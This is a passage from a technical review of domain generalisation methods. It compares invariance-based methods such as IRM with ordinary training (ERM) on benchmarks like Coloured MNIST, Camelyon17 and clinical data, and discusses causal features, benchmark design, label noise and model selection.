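In the sentiment task, each domain is a person who rated sentences on a five-point scale, and the raters often disagreed about the same sentence. Each domain's description lists 12 facts about the rater, including age, income and politics. A linear classifier gained almost nothing from these facts, probably because it can only use them to shift its scores for each rater, not to change how a sentence affects those scores.

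The jump from 49.1% to 90.5% may not measure performance on new people. Twelve facts can nearly identify a person, and the paper doesn't state whether the raters in the test data also appear in the training data. The Amazon test used new reviewers and described each one with 20 of their other reviews. The gain there was 1.2 points, about the size of the uncertainty in the ERM result. The language results show that domain information can help prediction a lot, but they don't show that gains as large as those in the sentiment task carry over to unseen domains.

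PACS has little posterior drift, since a dog is labelled "dog" in both photos and sketches. As the theory predicts, adding a phrase such as "a pencil sketch" helped the large model less than the small one.

### The cost of a reversal

The argument for discarding domain-specific features is that their relation to the label can reverse. In the Coloured MNIST results above, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 97.5% to 7.6% as colour went from always matching the label to never matching it, while the accuracy of IRM stayed close to 70%.

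Suppose a model that uses colour is right 90% of the time in domains where the training relation holds and 10% of the time in domains where it reverses, while a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in every domain. The colour model has the higher average accuracy only if the relation holds in more than about 81% of new domains. Even then, it is wrong 90% of the time in the others, which may be unacceptable if each domain is a hospital.

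Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* that preserving the expressive visual features of large vision-language models can carry spurious cues from the training domains into the new model. They instead guide the model with text embeddings, because these retain the core meaning of an image and suppress much of what varies between domains. They report state-of-the-art results with several types of network, so discarding information can still be the better choice even when richer features are available.

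### What developers know about the new domain

Whether to keep the domain-specific part depends largely on what developers will know about the new domain when the model makes its predictions.

| Available from the new domain | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and relations may reverse | Use only the invariant part | Lower accuracy where the old relations hold |
| Nothing, but it resembles the training domains | Use both parts, as in MaskGen or mDSDI | Large errors after an unexpected reversal |
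| Unlabelled data | Relearn the unstable part, as in SFB | False confidence if the parts overlap |
| A description of the domain | Domain-informed ERM | A description that does not determine the relation |
| A few labelled examples | Re-estimate only the part that changes, as ISD does | Errors from the small sample |

A description of a new domain helps only if the training domains show what it implies. A model trained only on data from hospitals A and B can't learn what the name "hospital C" implies about the blood marker. Data from many hospitals might show that the marker's meaning depends on a particular treatment, and the model could then use hospital C's treatment policy to interpret the marker there.

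Developers may not need to supply the domain if the model can infer it from the input. Chest X-rays nearly always show which training hospital they came from, so a flexible network can learn a separate rule for each hospital without being given a description of it. Inferring the domain isn't enough at a new hospital, where the image may show that the scanner is unfamiliar but not how the scanner's traces relate to disease.

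## Do these methods predict better on new domains, and where do their errors come from?

On most benchmarks, methods that enforce invariance have not reliably beaten ordinary training (ERM) when researchers tuned both carefully. The test score alone doesn't show why. A model that misdiagnoses many patients at a new hospital may have discarded the information it needed, or kept it but learned a classifier that doesn't suit that hospital, and these problems need different remedies.

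### Splitting the error into four parts

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tell such problems apart by freezing a trained encoder and measuring four error rates:

1. the error of the trained classifier on the training domains;
2. the lowest error on the new domains that any linear classifier can reach with these features;
3. the error on the new domains of the linear classifier that works best for training and new domains together;
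4. the error of the trained classifier on the new domains, which is the usual test error.

Each rate is usually at least as high as the one before it, and the increases show where the error comes from. Suppose the four rates are 2%, 8%, 12% and 29%.

| Part of the error | Size (points) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | 2 | The model makes errors even in the training domains |
| Inseparable test features | 8 − 2 = 6 | Ill and healthy patients overlap in the new domain's features |
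| Training-test misalignment | 12 − 8 = 4 | The features separate the classes, but in different places in different domains |
| Non-invariant classifier | 29 − 12 = 17 | A classifier that works better everywhere exists, but training did not find it |

In this example, a better classifier on the same features would remove 17 of the 29 points. The calculation requires labels from the new domain, so researchers can use it to diagnose a method but not to train one.

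Galstyan and colleagues measure invariance by training linear probes to predict the domain and reporting how far each probe's accuracy exceeds chance. A probe that picks the correct domain out of four 70% of the time scores 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45. One probe distinguishes only the training domains, a second adds the new domains, and a third does the same within each class. The probes are linear because the label classifier is linear, so they don't detect domain information that the classifier couldn't use.

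If each class's features have the same distribution in the old and new domains, a classifier that makes no errors in training also makes none in the new domains. But a method can enforce this class-conditional invariance only on the training domains.

### Invariant in training, but not beyond

The first experiment used a version of Coloured MNIST with three digits and five domains. Each digit had its own random colour in each domain, so colour identified the digit perfectly within a domain but not across domains.

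All seven methods, including ERM, produced features that barely distinguished the training domains from one another. The new domain was still easy to distinguish from them, and the error there was usually above 0.8, which is worse than guessing among three digits. Underfitting and inseparable features contributed almost nothing to this error. The networks had kept the information about the digits, but the classifier couldn't use it in the new domain. A network can produce this pattern by learning which digit each training colour indicates and giving all the colours of a digit the same features, because it then has no rule for a new colour.

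The one exception was HSIC, a penalty on the statistical dependence between features and domain. When its weight was close to 1, the features became invariant across old and new domains, and the error on new domains fell to 0.09, the same as in training. A heavier penalty destroyed the features. With a weight of 0.1, the training error fell steadily, but the error on new domains stayed above 0.7 throughout training, and its source gradually shifted from underfitting to the other three kinds of error.

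### More invariant features, but worse ones

The second experiment used Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, where the task is to detect tumours in 450,000 small image patches. Tumours are equally common in every hospital's patches, so marginal invariance does not conflict with accurate prediction here.

This time, the features became about as invariant across old and new hospitals as across the training hospitals alone. But accuracy did not improve accordingly, and the amount of invariance did not correlate with the error at the new hospital. For the models that performed well, inseparable features were the largest source of error. This error was fairly stable while the hospitals were easy to tell apart, and varied widely only once the features became more invariant. Even ERM, which has no penalty, showed this pattern. Galstyan and colleagues say it is unclear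 whether the invariance caused the damage.

They then took a network pretrained without labels on ordinary photographs, froze its features, and trained only a linear classifier on the tissue images.

| Error on Camelyon17 | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from random weights | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| ERM, frozen pre-trained features | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| The same, without a penalty on large weights | **0.097** | **0.070** |
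| GroupDRO, frozen pre-trained features | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| IRM, frozen pre-trained features | 0.147 | 0.081 |

The error at the test hospital fell from 0.287 to 0.077, but the second network had a different architecture and was both pre-trained and frozen, so we can't credit the whole gain to keeping domain information. The gain at the validation hospital was also much smaller. Still, the result agrees with the earlier evidence that contrastive features can work well while keeping the domains apart. With good features, IRM and GroupDRO did no better than ERM.

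### The benchmark record

Doubts about these methods began with DomainBed, a test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020 and published in 2021. They compared methods on seven image collections under the same tuning rules, and no method clearly beat well-tuned ERM. The WILDS benchmark then tested IRM and CORAL on seven datasets from real applications. Neither improved on ERM, and both were more than 10 points less accurate than ERM on Camelyon17.

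Medical data gave similar results. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven other methods on intensive-care records and chest X-rays. When they trained models to predict deaths using data from three American regions and tested them on the South, ERM scored an AUC of 0.879. A model trained on data from the South scored 0.852, so the change of region had caused no loss for the other methods to correct, and heavier invariance penalties only lowered the score.

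The X-rays were a better test, because the new hospital was outside the United States and the models did lose accuracy there. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718, CORAL 0.756 and a model trained at the new hospital 0.841. But ERM's score varied a lot between repeats (standard deviation 0.053), and CORAL did slightly worse than ERM when the models predicted eight diagnoses at once.

One explanation is that benchmarks have too few domains. PACS, for example, offers only three for training. More images of cartoons help a model learn about cartoons, but they add little information about how domains vary. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a hardness result on the number of training domains needed for a small error in a new one.

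The evidence in 2026 is more mixed. MESSI and RC-Align, described earlier, both beat ERM by about 4 points on average across four image benchmarks. However, each method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and much of MESSI's gain came from its architecture. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that plain ERM is still often better than invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. They say this is because the training domains usually don't determine which features are invariant, and because the invariant features may predict only weakly in the new domain.

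### Large pre-trained models

The choice of pre-trained model now affects scores far more than the choice of method. In HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, an undated list of results, the top five entries all build on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They score between 62.5% and 65.5%, whereas ERM scored 47.3% in the MESSI comparison. The best entry in HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* scores 69.6%, whereas ERM scored 42.0% on that dataset in the MESSI comparison.

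These lists are weak evidence for the methods, because the leading entries don't include ERM with the same pre-trained model. They do show that a simple addition can matter a lot, since the GMDG method's score on TerraIncognita rose from 60.7% to 65% when its developers also used SWAD to average the network's weights during training. Where a direct comparison exists, ERM can score so high that it leaves little room for improvement. With the large DINOv2 model, it scored 96.1% on PACS in experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

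These high scores may not measure performance on unseen domains. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, which almost certainly included sketches, paintings and cartoons with captions naming the objects. If so, holding out the PACS sketches excludes sketches only from the last stage of training. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) treats this as leakage of test information through the pre-trained weights. Training from random weights would avoid it, but PACS and similar collections are too small for that. The paper suggests using weights from self-supervised pre-training, which needs no labels. This reduces the leakage, but pre-training on unlabelled sketches is still closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation.

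The benchmark scores alone don't show how much of the improvement comes from such exposure. Exposure can't explain all of it, since the frozen network in the Camelyon17 experiment had learned from ordinary photographs, not tissue slides. Earlier exposure helps a developer who only needs a model that recognises sketches, but it becomes a problem when the same score is used as evidence that the model will work with a new scanner or a new disease. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

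### Do causal features generalise better?

Tables of personal data allow a more direct test of the causal theory, because experts can sort the variables by hand according to whether they influence the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the variable. Their broader set of "arguably causal" variables also includes those that plausibly influence the outcome.

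In the diabetes task, for example, education and past smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is an effect of diabetes, so it belongs to neither the causal nor the arguably causal set.

Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, models with every available variable had the highest accuracy on both old and new domains, within the margin of error. Models with only the arguably causal variables came second, and those with only the causal variables came last. The models with every variable were also no more fragile than the causal models. In seven tasks, their accuracy fell significantly less between old and new domains.

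Some of the causal models were handicapped by having very little information. For predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 variables counted as causal. In seven tasks, the causal models mostly predicted the more common outcome. But the arguably causal sets were much larger, with 17 of the 25 variables in the diabetes task, and models using them did not beat models using all the variables either.

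Other results also favour using more variables:

- In the five tasks with known effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causal variables improved accuracy on new domains every time. Used alone, the effects did extremely badly in two of the five.
- IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods ran on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on a standard model with the arguably causal variables.
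- Invariant causal prediction, the procedure that tests every subset, found any causes at all in only one of six tasks.
- Among 500 random subsets of variables per task, almost none did significantly better than the full set. The few exceptions were all in a task about whether a student answers a question correctly, and they left out the skill being tested, which is clearly a cause.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple explanation. If the domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in the others. A flexible model trained on every variable and plenty of data will come close to it.

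### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of these tasks, chosen because the causal models had lost by the most. Many variables labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many variables not labelled causal, that relation hardly changed. Either the labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the causes and the outcome. In both cases, the theory's assumptions did not hold, so the experiment could not refute the theory.

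They also ran a simulation to show when causal features should win. In a simplified version,

outcome = x + s·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and x, r and the noise are independent with a variance of 1. Training data have s = 1, and s may change in a new domain. A model that uses only x has a squared error of 1 + s² there, while a model that uses both has 1 + (1 − s)². If s stays at 1, the errors are 2 and 1. If s falls to −1, they are 2 and 5. The two models are equally good at s = 0.5, so the relation between r and the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before dropping r pays off.

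This defends the theory better than the practice. Nastl and Hardt chose their causal variables from published research and expert advice, as a careful developer would, but this did not identify the stable ones. Checking stability directly requires data from several domains, and a relation that was stable across those domains can still change in a new one.

### Choosing among causal models with a few labels

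Developers can predict better on a new domain if they have a few labelled examples from it. Kostin and colleagues study this case for linear regression. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. It is then used on a population with different skin tones, which changes how one symptom relates to the disease. Nobody knows whether the other symptom's relationship to the disease has changed too. One candidate model uses only the causes, and another adds the uncertain symptom. The first is safer, but the second is more accurate if that symptom's relationship to the disease hasn't changed.

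Whether a small sample is enough to identify the better candidate depends on the margin, the difference between the candidates' errors in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues prove that their selection procedure needs a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to 1/margin, and that no procedure can work reliably with far fewer. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 requires about 100 patients. Choosing by average error on the new patients instead may require a number proportional to 1/margin², or about 10,000.

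Learning a linear model of d features from the new domain alone, to within ε of the lowest possible error, takes on the order of d/ε examples. If one of the candidates is good and the margins are wide enough, d examples suffice. For 20 features and an ε of 0.05, this reduces the number of examples from 400 to 20, again ignoring constants.

Larger changes between domains give larger margins, at least in the linear models the paper analyses. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, which agrees with the simulation by Machlanski and colleagues. However, the theorem does not help with domain generalisation itself.

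### Are the benchmarks at fault?

Robustness to spurious features doesn't raise a model's benchmark score if those features remain useful in the test domain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks have this flaw. Its sign is accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the test domain.

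Suppose a digit's colour matches its label for 90% of training images and its shape matches for 75%.

| Accuracy (%) | Training domains | New domain where colour matches 80% | New domain where colour matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses colour | **90** | **80** | 10 |
| Model that uses shape | 75 | 75 | **75** |

Colour is spurious in both new domains because its relation to the label has changed. But in the first, the colour model is still more accurate, so any method that removed colour would score lower on the benchmark. Removing colour improves accuracy only if colour matches fewer than 75% of labels in the new domain, in which case the model that is better in training does worse there.

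Salaudeen and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a shift between domains reveals that a model relies on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined do show a strong correlation between models' accuracy on the training domains and their accuracy on new ones. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change relationships in real data.

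Others had noticed parts of the problem earlier. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that the test images in a WILDS satellite dataset come from later years but do not reverse any spurious relation from training. Waterbirds and CelebA contain strong spurious relations, but their test data do not come from a new domain. Coloured MNIST has both strong spurious relations and a new test domain, but its images are far simpler than real ones.

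The term "new domain" also covers two different problems. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test inputs are of a kind not seen in training, from correlation shift, where spurious relations weaken or reverse. A new drawing style is mostly diversity shift, while reversed colours are correlation shift. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measured both in existing datasets and found that one dominates in most of them. Most methods did better on one group of datasets than on the other, so an average over many benchmarks can hide which kind of shift a method handles well.

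Salaudeen and colleagues explain why ERM can win these comparisons, but they do not show that invariant methods would win better-designed ones. Accuracy on the line could also mean that harmful reversals are rare in practice, in which case ERM is usually the right choice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, dispute that reading. Suppose one model is right on 70% of typical test images and 60% of unusual ones, and a second model is right on 80% and 50%. If a fifth of the images are unusual, the second model has higher overall accuracy (74% against 68%) even though it does worse on the unusual ones. The researchers searched standard test sets for groups of images where higher accuracy in training domains went with lower accuracy in the new one. A search like this will turn up some images by chance.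 But the groups it found were semantically coherent, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that they sometimes made up more than half of the test set.

### Tests where the spurious feature reverses

Zhang and colleagues had already built clinical tests with the kind of reversal that most benchmarks lack. They added an extra variable, a copy of the outcome with some errors, to the inputs of models that predict deaths in intensive care. In the strongest version, the copy was wrong for an average of 10% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the South. The table gives AUCs in the South, where a model trained without the copy scored about 0.87.

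| Average error of the copy in training | ERM | Best of seven other methods | ERM, chosen on a validation domain | Best of seven, chosen on a validation domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | **0.733** |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | **0.757** |
| 50% | 0.865 | **0.872** | 0.865 | 0.868 |

When the copy was highly misleading, ERM did much worse than chance, which left the other methods room to improve on it. But the best of them scored only 0.400 without a validation domain, far below a model that was not given the copy, and picking the best of seven after the test overstates how well they did. When the copy was uninformative on average, the methods were about equal. So the lack of reversals in benchmarks explains only part of the methods' poor record, because they recovered little of the loss when a reversal occurred.

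A subtler test made the death rate depend on sex one way in the training regions and the opposite way in the South. No method consistently beat ERM by a significant margin, and none was both fairer and more accurate. Adding each patient's sex as an input worsened the results, lowering ERM's AUC from 0.766 to 0.652.

### Label noise and the success on Coloured MNIST

IRM and V-REx do well on Coloured MNIST partly because a quarter of its labels are wrong. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain the connection by counting how many examples a network must memorise. Suppose there are n training images, colour matches the true label for a share γ of them, and a share η of the labels are wrong. A network that uses shape has to memorise only the wrong labels, or nη images. A network that uses colour has to memorise every image whose colour disagrees with its recorded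 label, which is

n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)].

The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). With 1,000 images and a γ of 0.9, relying on colour means memorising 100 extra images if the labels are clean, but only 50 if a quarter are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the disadvantage of relying on colour. Qiao and Low prove that, for linear classifiers with many more features than examples, ordinary training favours the spurious rule once the number of extra images to memorise is small enough compared with the difficulty of learning the stable rule. More data increases this number, which favours the stable rule.

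IRM and V-REx resist memorisation because their penalties discourage the model from becoming very confident about individual examples. On Coloured MNIST, ERM performed about as well as both methods when there was almost no label noise, but they clearly outperformed it as the noise increased.

This advantage did not carry over to real images. With 10% label noise, IRM had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on all four tested versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. V-REx beat ERM on two and lost on the other two. On Office-Home, ERM scored 62.2%, IRM 61.2% and V-REx 60.6%. Mixup was the most consistent winner on the datasets with new domains. It trains on blends of pairs of images and isn't designed to enforce invariance. Qiao and Low suggest that pre-training reduces memorisation because networks then need fewer training steps, and that real spurious features may be harder to learn than colour.

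Label noise also complicates the dispute over benchmarks. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that after label noise was added to Coloured MNIST and a set of satellite images, models with higher accuracy on the old domains tended to have lower accuracy on new ones. On the satellite images, the two accuracies still rose together if training stopped before the network had fitted the wrong labels. The relation therefore depends on training as well as on the dataset.

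### Choosing a model without data from the new domain

Researchers have to choose each method's settings, such as the weight of its penalty. The obvious rule, picking the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains, works against invariance. On Coloured MNIST, IRM was much less accurate than ERM in the training domains, so a researcher following this rule would choose ERM, or an IRM model whose penalty is too weak to have much effect. This is one reason IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST disappeared when researchers stopped using the test domain to choose its settings.

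Choosing models by their scores on the test domain avoids this problem but uses information that developers won't have. It also inflates scores through luck. If 20 equally good models have test scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will score about 1.9 points above their average. Many of the gains in this literature are no larger than that, so a method can appear better just because it was tried with more settings than the others. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends testing each trained model on several new domains, since settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

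A compromise is to hold out one training domain and choose the model that does best on it. In the strongest clinical test, this raised ERM's AUC from 0.305 to 0.678, a larger gain than any of the seven methods made over ERM under either rule. But Zhang and colleagues had designed the validation domain to lie between the training domains and the South, with a copy of the label that was right half the time. Developers rarely know that a held-out hospital differs from the training hospitals in the same way that a new hospital will.

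Galstyan and colleagues measured how well a held-out domain works for choosing a model when nobody has designed that domain. On their version of Coloured MNIST, the correlation between accuracy on the validation and test domains was 0.98 for the HSIC penalty, 0.80 for CORAL and 0.31 for DANN. On Camelyon17 there was essentially no correlation, so knowing which model was best for the fourth hospital was almost no help in choosing one for the fifth. Developers can supplement a held-out domain with simulated ones. Duan and colleagues recommend creating datasets with realistic shifts and reporting the worst result along with the average.
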